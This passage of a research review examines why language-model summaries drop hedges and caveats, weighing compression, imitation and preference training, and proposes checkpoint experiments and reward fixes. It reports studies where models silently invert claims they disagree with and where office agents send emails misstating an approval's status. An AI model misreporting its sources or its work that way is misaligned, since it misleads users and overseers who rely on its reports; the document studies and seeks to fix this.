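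A difference in length could bias the result either way. Shorter model summaries would have had less room for scope limits. Longer ones would have had more chances to include a broad conclusion, and one was enough for the whole summary to count as too broad. If each claim had a 10% chance of being too broad, a summary with three claims would have a 27% chance of containing at least one such claim, and a summary with eight would have a 57% chance.

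*Journal Watch* is also unusually careful human writing, produced by experts for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate. The models weren't told to write for clinicians, so they may have been imitating the press releases and popular articles that are common on the web. The result is good evidence that these models didn't write like careful specialists, but it doesn't show whether they wrote like people in general.

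Peters and Chin-Yee suggest three causes of overgeneralization but don't test them. Models may have absorbed the tendency from human text, much as they absorb gender bias. Fine-tuning may have damaged skills they learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). Or preference training may have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers because human judges preferred them. To support this third explanation, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then only a research preview, overgeneralized less than other new models. This is weak support, because a preview can already have gone through preference training, and both finished Claude models had slightly lower rates than the preview on the simple prompt.

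### From speech to written prose

If models copy human conventions, they should change the kind of hedge as well as the number when they turn speech into a written summary. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) measured this in 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Qwen2 7B, a small model, summarized the transcripts. The researchers then counted conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "I feel that" and "kind of", separately from formal ones, such as "it is considered that" and "in some cases".

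Conversational hedges fell from about 5% of words to 0.9%. Formal hedges rose slightly, to 0.5%, so they replaced at most about a seventh of the conversational hedges that disappeared. In a separate word count, terms for certainty and terms for tentativeness both became less common.

This fits a change of register, meaning the style that suits a situation, better than a bias towards confidence. Such a bias should have produced more words of certainty and fewer formal hedges, but the summaries had the opposite. Human editors make similar changes when they turn an interview into an article. Some of the lost words, such as "kind of", are often fillers that express little doubt, but the list of conversational hedges also includes "might". A change of register can therefore remove real caveats even if the model has no bias towards confidence.

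The reward model tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* scored plain answers above both hedged and emphatic ones, so preference training on such scores could also make both words of certainty and words of doubt less common. It wouldn't explain why formal hedges increased.

In another part of the study, a model picked out sentences about health and kept their original wording. The rate of hedges in these extracts didn't change significantly, so the health claims were probably hedged about as often as the rest. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the hedges were mostly in idle chat that any summary would skip. However, the extracts missed most of the relevant sentences in the eight videos that the researchers checked.

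These word counts don't measure whether caveats survived, because a hedge could have disappeared along with its claim. The summarizer is also small and had already been trained as an assistant. Of the 74 videos, 64 contained misinformation, which may not have typical hedges. A second model that had to spot the misleading videos missed 1 of the 64 when it read full transcripts and 32 when it read summaries. The missing hedges may not explain this difference, because Wake and colleagues found several other changes in the summaries, including fewer emotional words and more institutional and technical terms.

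### Do models strengthen what they already believe?

A model could also strengthen a claim because its training text strongly supports it. Belem and colleagues found a correlation (Kendall's tau) of about −0.1 between a model's support for a claim and the change in the claim's certainty, which counts against this explanation. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 45% of pairs of claims, the claim that the model supports more is also the one that it strengthened more. If the explanation were right, that figure should be well above 50%.

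The test is less informative about claims on which models have firm views. Many SPICED findings are narrow results, such as how many genes changed in tumors after patients ate walnuts, and a model may have little basis for believing or doubting them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that belief affects reporting when a source contradicts something a model holds firmly, but has little effect on subjective topics. Belief therefore seems a poor explanation for everyday inflation, though it may matter for summaries of false or disputed claims.

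### What would separate imitation from preference training

The SPICED pairs offer a way to test, without new models, whether language models copy journalists. If they do, they should tend to inflate the same findings that journalists inflated. The test would have to compare findings that were about equally certain to begin with, so that all could be inflated by a similar amount.

A more direct test would be to give base models the same task. They have had no preference training, so if they inflate certainty as often as finished assistants do, preference training isn't necessary for the effect. If they mostly keep the original level of certainty, pretraining text alone isn't enough, and the cause must lie in the example answers or preferences used in later training.

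Base models are hard to test because they don't reliably follow instructions. Researchers usually show them a few examples of the task first, but a base model will copy how the examples treat hedges as well as their format. It would be more likely to drop hedges if the examples came from newspapers and to keep them if the examples were carefully faithful.

Researchers could test whether a base model drops hedges by imitating human writing if they measure probabilities instead of generating text. They could give the model a hedged source sentence followed by a neutral phrase such as "In other words," and compare the probabilities of "X may reduce relapse" and "X reduces relapse". Repeating this with an unhedged source would account for some wordings being more common everywhere. Replacing the neutral phrase with "Press release:" or "Journal abstract:" would then show how much the genre matters.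 If the model is imitating human writing, the hedge should be much less likely after "Press release:" than after "Journal abstract:".

The choice of base model also matters, because recent web text probably includes a good deal of writing by chat assistants. A new base model could therefore have picked up habits that came from another model's preference training. A base model trained on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, would largely avoid this problem.

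## The same model before and after preference training

A base model could show whether imitating human writing is enough to make a model drop hedges. Attributing the loss to preference training requires comparing two checkpoints of one model, saved just before and just after that stage. The later checkpoint started as an exact copy of the earlier one, so if the earlier one keeps "may" in a summary and the later one drops it, something in preference training caused the change. Comparing finished assistants from different companies can't show this because they differ in too many other ways.

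Even comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training doesn't fully isolate the effect of learning which answers judges chose. The model also reads a lot of new text during that training, and it could pick up habits by imitating the chosen answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* controlled for this by training one copy of a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model with DPO and another only to imitate the chosen answers. The imitating copy was not significantly better than the original at summarizing, while DPO's summaries won about 61% of their comparisons. Those figures are for overall quality, but the same control would work for hedges.

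### Reporting claims that a model disbelieves

In the closest published study, *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei and colleagues tested whether models report a claim differently when they disagree with it. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study at many institutions, so only the claim differs. In one pair, one document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the other says on their stomachs. A faithful summary reports whichever conclusion the document contains.

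The researchers asked 22 checkpoints from eight model families to summarize each document in one sentence, and Qwen 2.5 32B judged the summaries. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. It failed if it hedged the claim, corrected it, refused the task, or reported the opposite claim without warning (a "silent inversion"). In a check of 100 summaries, the majority of five human raters agreed with the judge on whether each one was faithful.

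The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

gap = faithful summaries when the model agrees (%) − faithful summaries when it disagrees (%)

Every checkpoint had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Zahraei and colleagues could follow the gap through training for four models: two versions of Tülu 3 and two models from OLMo 3, another open family from the Allen Institute for AI. The final stage of training rewards answers that can be checked.

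| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Gap after final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO made the models worse mainly at summarizing claims they disagreed with. Tülu 3 8B was faithful to 89.6% of those claims before DPO and 70.1% afterward. For claims it agreed with, the rate barely changed, from 95.9% to 96.2%.

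The size of the jump depends heavily on the task, though. Zahraei and colleagues also had the models reason before summarizing, answer a question about the document, decide whether the document supported the claim, and extract its conclusion almost word for word. These are the gaps before and after DPO:

| Task | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 6.3 → 26.1 | 4.2 → 31.2 | 5.0 → 11.3 | 12.3 → 24.7 |
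| Reason, then summarize | 19.1 → 21.6 | 15.3 → 26.1 | 9.0 → 15.1 | 17.2 → 25.8 |
| Answer a question | 26.3 → 23.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 14.8 |
| Decide on support | 28.2 → 31.4 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 |
| Extract | 1.2 → 12.1 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 6.7 → 3.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

The gap grew in 17 of the 20 comparisons. But for Tülu 3 8B, the results on questions alone would suggest that DPO helped slightly. Apparently the SFT checkpoint could already override a source but rarely did so when given the plain request for a summary.

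### How much each stage contributed

DPO starts from the SFT checkpoint, so the 26.1 points for Tülu 3 8B include the 6.3 already present before DPO. To separate the stages under controlled conditions, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from the Llama 3.1 8B base model with Tülu 3's data and methods. They did this once with all the data and once without the examples a classifier had marked as safety-related, such as refusals and warnings.

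| Training data | Gap after SFT | Added by DPO | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 9.7 | 12.1 | 21.8 |
| Safety examples removed | 8.7 | 11.5 | 20.2 |

By this count, SFT produced a little over 40% of the gap and DPO produced the rest. But the base model wrote no summaries, so the SFT figure includes any gap the base model already had.

Removing the safety examples modestly reduced the gap after DPO for documents on safety topics, such as health misinformation and social stereotypes, from 40.4 to 32.9 points. For documents on facts and mathematics, the gap rose from 20.8 to 25.0. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but about four-fifths of the gap on those topics remained without the safety examples. The classifier may have missed some of these examples, or models may also learn to correct a source from ordinary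 preference data.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of DPO itself from the effect of the preference data. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the data often marked faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the worse answer. When they rebuilt the pairs to favor faithful summaries, the gap roughly halved, which suggests that the preference data matters a good deal.

### What the reward model favors

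Zahraei and colleagues also gave Tülu 3's public reward model 1,880 pairs of responses, each with a faithful and an unfaithful report of the same document. They wrote the responses from fixed templates so that differences in length and fluency would not affect the scores.

| Type of claim | Faithful response scored higher | Average lead of the faithful response |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective (contested history, politics, open scientific questions) | 97.4% | 3.23 |
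| Safety | 78.6% | 0.78 |
| Facts and mathematics | 78.0% | 1.19 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 3.23 means that a judge would choose the faithful response about 96% of the time, and a lead of 0.78 means about 69%. The reward model favored faithful reports in all three groups, but much less strongly on safety topics. The exception was plain factual errors, such as a document claiming that the Sun orbits the Earth, where the faithful response scored higher only 23.1% of the time.

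The result for safety topics isn't robust. When the researchers used summaries that models had actually written, the unfaithful ones scored slightly higher, by an average of 0.071, which could be due to chance. They suggest that these unfaithful summaries were often fluent, well-organized corrections, which the reward model scored highly for their quality. DPO also doesn't use a reward model, so these scores are only indirect evidence of what the model learned from the preference data.

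The subjective group is probably the most relevant to caveats, because a model summarizing a new trial usually has no strong prior about the result. In that group, the reward model strongly favored responses that matched the source. But the study doesn't report a comparison of responses that differ only in a hedge, so the reward model could favor both reporting the right claim and stating it too confidently.

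### How far this bears on caveats

The documents in this study had few caveats to lose, because the templates presented every claim as the firm conclusion of a large study. The evaluation measured whether models added doubt to a claim or replaced it, and counted an added hedge as a failure, so a model that always changed "may" to "does" could have had a perfect score. Even phrases such as "according to the document" could count as failures if they distanced the summary from the claim, although attribution is often a useful caveat.

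Still, the rate of added hedges gives some indication of whether DPO made models more assertive, since more assertive models should add fewer. The 612 subjective documents, counting both in each pair, are the best test because the models had little reason to dispute the claims in them. Tülu 3 70B added a hedge to about 31 of its summaries before DPO and 3 afterward. For OLMo 3 32B, the number rose slightly, from about 4 to 10.

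On safety claims that the models disagreed with, both models added more hedges after DPO:

| Model | Hedges added before DPO | Hedges added after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 9.3% | 15.0% |

Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO "trains away the hedges and disclaimers" that would have made an override visible. They are describing safety topics, but Tülu's hedges became twice as common on those topics. Silent inversions rose more, from 6.2% to 46.9% of Tülu 3 70B's summaries of safety claims. Tülu's results on subjective topics partly fit the description.

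The drop from 31 hedges to 3 is the result in the study that comes closest to showing that preference training makes a model write more confidently. But the sources didn't contain those hedges, so leaving them out made the summaries more faithful. DPO could have taught the model either to match the source's certainty more closely or to write more confidently regardless of the source, and only a test on sources with hedges could show which.

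Other results count against the idea that preference training makes models more assertive in general. With the plain summary prompt, every checkpoint was faithful to at least 86.6% of the subjective claims it was meant to disagree with. Zahraei and colleagues also had seven finished assistants summarize 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The assistants added hedges when summarizing between 22.6% and 34.1% of the posts, so preference training hadn't stopped them from expressing doubt when they disbelieved a claim.

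A further test included a base model without asking it to write anything. Zahraei and colleagues sampled summaries from the final OLMo 3 7B model, sorted them into faithful and unfaithful, and calculated how strongly each earlier checkpoint associated a summary with its document:

score = [log P(summary given the document) − log P(summary alone)] / length of the summary

Training as a whole, from the base model to the final one, made the model prefer faithful summaries more on subjective topics and on facts and mathematics. On safety topics it made the model prefer them less, with a sharp dip after DPO.

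However, we can learn little from this result about a tendency toward confident wording, because the formula largely cancels it out. If preference training made "X reduces relapse" more probable everywhere, both terms in the brackets would rise by about the same amount and the score would barely change. The formula measures how much a summary depends on the document, which is closer to the source sensitivity described earlier. A model could become more sensitive to its sources and also more inclined to use confident wording.

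### Assistants that add doubt on request

Recent assistants give another reason to doubt that training has produced one fixed level of confidence. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, recent GPT models added doubts that the paragraph gave no grounds for. In paragraphs analyzing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%.

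None of the models added such qualifications when asked only to polish the text. When asked to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as it did for the peer-review request. The same model can therefore be cautious or plain depending on the request, which fits a task-dependent reward better than a uniform reward for confidence. But Liao and colleagues compared released models, which can differ in their pretraining and every later stage, so their results don't show where the habit came from. They also looked mainly at added doubts, and a model could add new caveats while dropping existing ones.

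Models that act as judges don't consistently prefer confident or cautious prose either. In the same study, AI reviewers gave revised paragraphs lower scores after the researchers removed only the added qualifications. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, adding hedges to confidently written versions of papers lowered the scores from all three reviewing models, as did adding strengtheners to cautious versions. The results may differ because the qualifications in the revised paragraphs answered likely objections, while *Style over Substance?* inserted hedges with word lists and simple rules. If developers train assistants on such judgments, the effect on caveats could depend on what each caveat contributes to the argument.

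### The missing experiment

A search found no studies that measure hedge survival in summaries across base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints, though some come close. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) compared SFT summarizers with preference-trained ones on Reddit posts and news stories, but it scored overall faithfulness, which could improve even if hedges disappeared. Belem and colleagues measured certainty directly, but their five main models were all instruction-tuned. The earlier comparison of GPT-3 versions covered the right stages, but it examined answers to questions, not summaries.

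The missing experiment could use OLMo 3 7B, which has public checkpoints for the base model, SFT, DPO and the final stage. Each checkpoint would summarize the same sources at the source's full length, half of it and a tenth of it. For a 240-word abstract, that means 240, 120 and 24 words.

Each source would have a hedged and an unhedged version, like the pairs proposed earlier for testing reward models. *Style over Substance?* made small edits by rule and then counted hedges and strengtheners to check them, and that method could help here. A person should also read the edited sources, because a hedge can make a later sentence sound odd.

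The main outcome would be caveat survival in the hedged versions. The unhedged versions are needed because a model that added "may" to everything would have perfect survival. A simple correction is

sensitivity = hedges kept in summaries of hedged sources (%) − hedges added in summaries of unhedged sources (%)

Two checkpoints that each keep 90% of hedges have the same caveat survival. But if one adds hedges to 5% of plain claims and the other to 80%, their sensitivities are 85 and 10 points.

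Several details would matter:

- The claims should concern invented drugs or findings published after the model's training, so that the model has no firm belief to defend.
- The experiment should measure one-word hedges, scope limits and sentences about limitations separately.
- Models often miss a word limit, so the comparison should use only summaries that are close to the required length.
- Each source should have one main claim. Otherwise the checkpoints may keep different claims at one tenth of the length, and the survival rates would describe different sets.

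The last point also affects how many sources the experiment needs. Suppose survival is 80% after SFT and 75% after DPO. With 1,000 claims in each group, that difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. If only a third of the claims reached the shortest summaries, the same difference would be about 1.5 times its standard error, which is easy to get by chance. (Pairing the checkpoints' summaries of the same source would probably help.)

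Training another copy of the SFT model to imitate only the chosen answers would complete the design. If this copy dropped as many hedges as the DPO checkpoint, the cause would be the wording of the chosen answers rather than the comparison with rejected ones.

### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement | Compression | Preference training | Imitation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at equal length, before DPO | Nearly complete | Nearly complete | Already low | Somewhat reduced |
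| Change from SFT to DPO at equal length | None | Clear fall | Little or none | Clear fall |
| Change from equal length to one tenth | Steep fall at every checkpoint | Little further fall | Similar to human summaries of the same length | Steep fall, from a lower start after DPO |
| Which caveats disappear | Long ones before short ones | Short ones too, even with room to spare | Those that human writers usually drop | Short ones after DPO, long ones when room is tight |
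| Asking for a press release instead of an abstract | No effect at the same length | Depends on what judges reward in each genre | Large effect, even in the base model | Some effect at every checkpoint |

The equal-length results are the most informative, because if models drop caveats for lack of room, they should drop almost none there. Belem and colleagues have already found inflation at matched length in fully trained assistants, so the open question is whether it first appears in the base model, after SFT or after DPO.

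A mixture is harder to recognize than the table suggests. Suppose the SFT checkpoint keeps 95% of hedges at equal length and 60% at one tenth, and that DPO multiplies the odds of keeping a hedge by 0.135, as in the earlier example with a reward difference of 2β. Survival would then fall as follows:

| Length | After SFT | After DPO | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 72% | 23 points |
| One tenth | 60% | 17% | 43 points |

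The bias from preference training is the same in both rows. It lowers the percentage of hedges that survive more when room is short because they were already less likely to survive. Researchers should therefore compare odds as well as percentages before concluding that the two causes reinforce each other.

### Giving the base model a fair test

The base model would need worked examples in its prompt, and, as mentioned earlier, it might copy how they treat hedges. *Direct Preference Optimization* gave its base model two such examples in a dialogue experiment.

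The style of the prompt may matter as much as the examples. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted expressions of uncertainty in the output of small models trained only to predict text. GPT-2 Medium, trained on web pages, used them in about 4% of its responses, whether or not the topic was familiar. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia never went above 0.7%. The paper concludes that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses doubt. The languages and models also differed, so that conclusion is too strong, but the comparison suggests that a base model will hedge about as often as the kind of text it seems to be continuing.

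One remedy is to give every checkpoint the same two sets of examples, one that keeps all the hedges and one that drops them. If the base model's survival rate is 90% with the first set and 30% with the second, while the DPO checkpoint's stays near 50% with both, the base model has no single rate to compare. The result would still show that later training had made the model less responsive to the examples. The trained checkpoints should also receive an ordinary request in their usual chat format, because that is how people use them.

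Another remedy is to extend the probability test proposed earlier for base models to every checkpoint. For a given source, let

λ = log P("X reduces relapse") − log P("X may reduce relapse")

where both probabilities are for the next sentence of a summary. A positive λ means that the checkpoint favors the plain version. Under the exact solution for preference training given earlier, the term Z(x) cancels when one probability is divided by the other, so

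λ after training − λ before training = [r(plain) − r(hedged)] / β

The change in λ therefore estimates how much the training rewarded the plain version, even without access to a reward model. If λ rises by 2 for both the hedged source and its unhedged twin, training has made the model favor confident prose in general. If λ falls by 2 for the hedged source and rises by 2 for the unhedged one, training has made the model better match the source's level of confidence.

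Real training stops short of the exact solution, so the estimate would be approximate. Scoring fixed sentences also ignores other ways to express doubt, such as "early results point to". A checkpoint could give "may" a low probability and still write a properly cautious summary, so researchers would need to check the scores against summaries the model writes.

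## What each explanation implies for fixes

A developer whose summaries lose caveats can try a fix without waiting for the checkpoint experiment. But each explanation supports a different fix, and one aimed at the wrong cause may change very little. For example, raising a word limit won't bring back "may" if the model also drops it from long summaries.

| Main cause | Remedy | What the remedy should leave unfixed |
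|---|---|---|
| Lack of room | A higher limit, or choosing the caveats before writing | Changes that save no space, such as "suggests" to "shows" |
| No slot for the caveat | A field that can hold the real status | Hedges that disappear from free text |
| Preference training | A corrected reward, or new preference pairs | Long caveats under a tight limit, and habits from before preference training |
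| Imitation | Instructions and examples that name the register | A preference for plain wording in every register |

Researchers have tested several of these remedies, though mostly on related problems rather than on caveat survival itself.

### More room, or caveats first

A higher length limit should mainly bring back long caveats, such as "in adults under 40" or a paragraph on limitations, and have much less effect on one-word hedges.

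If the length limit can't change, the developer can have the model list each claim with its caveats first, then choose which claims to include, keeping each claim and its caveats together. To save space, the model must then drop whole claims rather than just their caveats. If a bare claim takes 5 words and a qualified one takes 10, a 60-word summary has room for 12 bare claims or 6 qualified ones. A doctor choosing a treatment would probably prefer the six, while someone looking for papers to read might prefer the twelve.

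This method fails if the model strengthens claims while making the list. "The trial suggests that X reduces relapse" might go into the list as "X reduces relapse", and the next step would have no hedge to preserve. The model should therefore copy the caveats word for word, so that a program can check that they appear in the source.

Ma and colleagues used a similar check for an agent that audits the records of other agents. The auditor had to support each finding with exact quotations, and a program looked for each quotation at the cited step. With these rules, the program could trace the citations for 80 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model reported its findings in free text. The check confirms that a quotation is real, but it doesn't detect whether the sentence after it limits the claim.

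### A field that agents can't fill by guessing

In the office simulation, adding approval fields to the customer record did not reduce false emails, possibly because agents filled in the fields themselves and could enter a false approval as easily as a true one. Ma and colleagues argue for representing the true state of the decision and also linking it to the approver's own record.

Another scenario from the same project shows what a stricter field can do. An employee's assistant asks a planning question of a specialist agent that can read records the employee isn't allowed to see. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist never asked what the employee was allowed to see, though it could have.

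The repair added four required fields to the assistant's request: who was asking, which record the question concerned or whose it was, what the asker was allowed to see, and the question itself. The system took the asker's identity and permissions from its own data and rejected incomplete requests before they reached the specialist. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee (95% confidence interval 0% to 16.1%), and every run still produced an answer on the topic.

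Permissions are easier to enforce than caveats because the system already has an official list of permissions. A decision's status is similar if the committee records its decisions. The doubt in a medical abstract has no such record, so the closest equivalent is a field that holds the source's exact wording. A field will not help, however, if the next agent reads only the free-text summary.

### Deadlines and merge rules

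The other conditions in the office simulation changed the pressure on agents or the rules they followed. Counting unsent emails as well as false ones gives a better picture of what each change did. Each condition had 30 runs:

| Condition | False email sent | Email sent without a false status | No email sent | False share of sent emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | 12 | 9 | 43% |
| No time pressure | 5 | 8 | 17 | 38% |
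| Extra approval fields | 12 | 13 | 5 | 48% |
| Prefer the less committal version | 5 | 16 | 9 | 24% |
| Automatic query to the approver | 7 | 13 | 10 | 35% |

(The split between sent and unsent emails in the last row follows from the total of 100 emails sent in all conditions.)

Removing time pressure meant moving the end of the quarter from 18 days away to 120 and cutting the talk of urgency from the meeting. False emails fell from 9 to 5, but mostly because agents sent fewer emails overall. The share of emails that were false hardly changed.

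The rule to prefer the less committal version looks most promising, although chance could explain differences this small. The rule can work only if at least one version still has the caveat. It would also give the wrong answer if the committee had approved the discount and one document was out of date.

Ma and colleagues also had agents design and review a repair for this scenario. It strengthened the sales agent's last check before sending, so that the email would not present unfinished steps as complete. The sales agent sent the email in all 20 new runs, and 3 of the emails misstated the decision.

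The failure rate in the retest was 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 36.0%. The original runs of this scenario had a 25% failure rate across ten models, but the retest used only GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of them. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5, had sent false emails in 2 of 15 and 3 of 15 runs without the repair. The retest therefore doesn't show that the repair helped.

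The three remaining failures suggest why a stronger final check isn't enough. In some, an outdated summary replaced a genuine approval, and in others an early document had already described an unapproved request as approved. The sales agent had no single, dated record of the decision to check the documents against.

### Instructions and examples

If a model copies the habits of news writing, an instruction that names the desired register, or asks for certainty to stay the same, should help. Belem and colleagues tested three instructions on their scientific tasks, adding them one at a time. The model had to keep the meaning, then also avoid unsupported content, then also keep the source's certainty. These are the averages for the five main models:

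| | Paraphrases | News rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty changed, original request | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| Certainty changed, all three instructions | 40.1% | 41.9% |

The instructions cut the difference between the two tasks from 13.7 points to 1.8. The imitation explanation predicts this drop, since the instructions would override the conventions of news writing. But a reward that favors different tones for different tasks could also produce it, so the drop doesn't show where the habit came from.

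The instruction about certainty did something that the other two did not. In paraphrases, inflation fell from 26.7% to 25.8% with the first instruction, to 24.6% with the second, and to 19.4% with the third. Asking a model to keep the meaning apparently doesn't make it treat "may" as part of the meaning. (The order was fixed, so the experiment can't show how well the instruction about certainty would work alone.)

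With all three instructions, models still changed the level of certainty in roughly 40% of rewrites. About a fifth of the rewrites were too confident and another fifth were too cautious, so measuring only the average change in certainty would make the problem seem to have disappeared.

Some of that 40% is probably judge error. If the judge caught every real change and had the same 13% false-alarm rate as in the earlier trial, the true figure would be about 31%.

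An instruction should name the caveats to keep, such as hedges, study populations and sample sizes. Asking only for accuracy works less well, since the accuracy prompt in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment made overgeneralization more common.

Belem and colleagues suggest that worked examples could make the task clearer than instructions alone. The examples should include both hedged claims and claims that the source states plainly, because if every example contains "may", the model could learn to add it everywhere. If preference training is the main cause, examples may have less effect than they would on a base model, because the training has made one style more likely whatever the prompt contains.

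### Correcting the reward

Developers can intervene in preference training by changing the reward model's scores or the data behind them. Fein and colleagues corrected the scores without retraining the reward models.

Before a reward model gives an answer its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collected these lists for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. The average for the hedged versions minus the average for the plain ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then replaced h with

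h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction p, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1, the corrected list has no component along p.

The correction greatly reduced the penalty for hedging. A reward model still scored the plain version higher when it could identify the right answer, but it now scored the hedged version higher when it couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

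In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers. They measured how closely the confidence label that a reward model preferred matched its success at picking the right answer. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For this test they removed the directions associated with the three labels:

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
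|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The best removal strength differs between models. Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models. The same directions apparently contain both a bias toward confidence and useful information about when confidence is justified.

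This could be a problem for summaries. Earlier, an invented reward model had a taste for confidence of 2 and a sensitivity to the source of 1, so it gave the plain summary a lead of 2 − 1 = 1 even when the source had a hedge. The correction could then have several effects:

| Effect of the correction | Lead of the plain summary, hedged source | Lead of the plain summary, plain source |
|---|---|---|
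| None | 1 | 3 |
| Removes only the taste for confidence | −1 | 1 |
| Removes the taste and the sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses the taste | −3 | −1 |

The correction is meant to remove only the reward model's bias toward confident prose, so that it gives the higher score to whichever summary matches its source. If the correction also removes the model's sensitivity to hedges, hedges will no longer affect its scores. If it reverses the bias, training will teach the assistant to hedge everything. Fein and colleagues tested mainly question answering and didn't train an assistant with the corrected scores, so we can't tell from their results which of these would happen.

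Even a perfectly neutral reward would only stop preference training from removing more caveats. Under the formula given earlier, an assistant rewarded equally for two wordings uses each as often as it did before the training. If it had learned from news stories to keep only half of all hedges, it would still keep half. Getting it to keep more requires a reward for matching the source.

### Calibrating confidence to an answer or to a source

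Leng and colleagues developed two ways to reward well-placed confidence. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence scores on answers that judges chose and low scores on answers that judges rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + w(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, s is the assistant's stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Suppose the running average is 1:

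| Answer | Stated confidence 0.9 | Stated confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (r = 2) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Poor (r = 0) | −0.8 | 0.6 |

Confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. Neither method needs a list of correct answers. Compared with standard preference training, retraining the reward model reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school math problems by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

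For summaries, however, this reward has the wrong target, because its formula doesn't account for the researchers' "may." A clear, accurate summary of the small trial would probably earn an above-average score, and the adjustment would then encourage the assistant to be more confident.

A reward for summaries would have to compare the certainty of the summary with that of its source. Belem and colleagues propose training that penalizes changes in certainty, along with supervised training on rewrites that preserve it. In its simplest form, using their measure δ of the change in certainty, the penalty could be

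adjusted reward = r − w|δ|

Suppose the plain summary starts with a lead of 2β, as in the earlier example, and dropping "may" raises certainty by 0.3. If w is 10β, the penalty is 3β and the hedged summary leads by β. An assistant that kept half of its hedges before training would now keep 73%. If w is 20β, the hedged summary leads by 4β and the assistant would keep 98%. The penalty applies equally to adding "may" to a plain claim, so it doesn't reward needless hedging.

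An assistant could avoid this penalty by leaving out every claim with a hedge, so the reward would also need to depend on which claims the summary includes. The measure of δ also has to be reliable. The current judge agrees only moderately with human readers, and thousands of rounds of training against it could teach an assistant to use wordings that the judge scores incorrectly.

### Rebuilding the preference pairs

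Developers can also change the data used in preference training. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt their DPO pairs to favor faithful summaries, the faithfulness gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is the best evidence that new preference data can make a model report its sources more faithfully.

The remaining gap is close to the 9.7 points measured in their own model after supervised fine-tuning. If those runs are comparable, the new pairs removed nearly all of the gap that DPO had added and left the part that existed before it. The formula for preference training would also predict this result if the remaining gap had a cause earlier than that training.

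A model trained on the same pairs might not learn to keep hedges, and could even become more likely to drop them. Every document in the pairs presented its claim as firm, so the model could learn to write firmly whatever the source contains.

Preference pairs for caveats would need some sources that hedge and some that don't. The preferred summary would keep "may" when the source says "X may reduce relapse" and leave it out when the source says "X reduces relapse". The two summaries in each pair should also be equally long and well written, so that the model doesn't learn from those differences instead.

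### Checking against the source

Adding a reviewer at the end of a chain requires no other changes, but a reviewer that sees only the summary can't know that the source contained "may". "X reduces relapse" looks complete without it, and by the data-processing inequality, the reviewer can't recover information about the source that the summary lost. In *Hallucination Snowball*, a late check reduced the share of errors that survived from 60.7% to only 58.4%.

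Such a reviewer can still catch claims that conflict with something else in the chain, but a missing hedge usually creates no such conflict.

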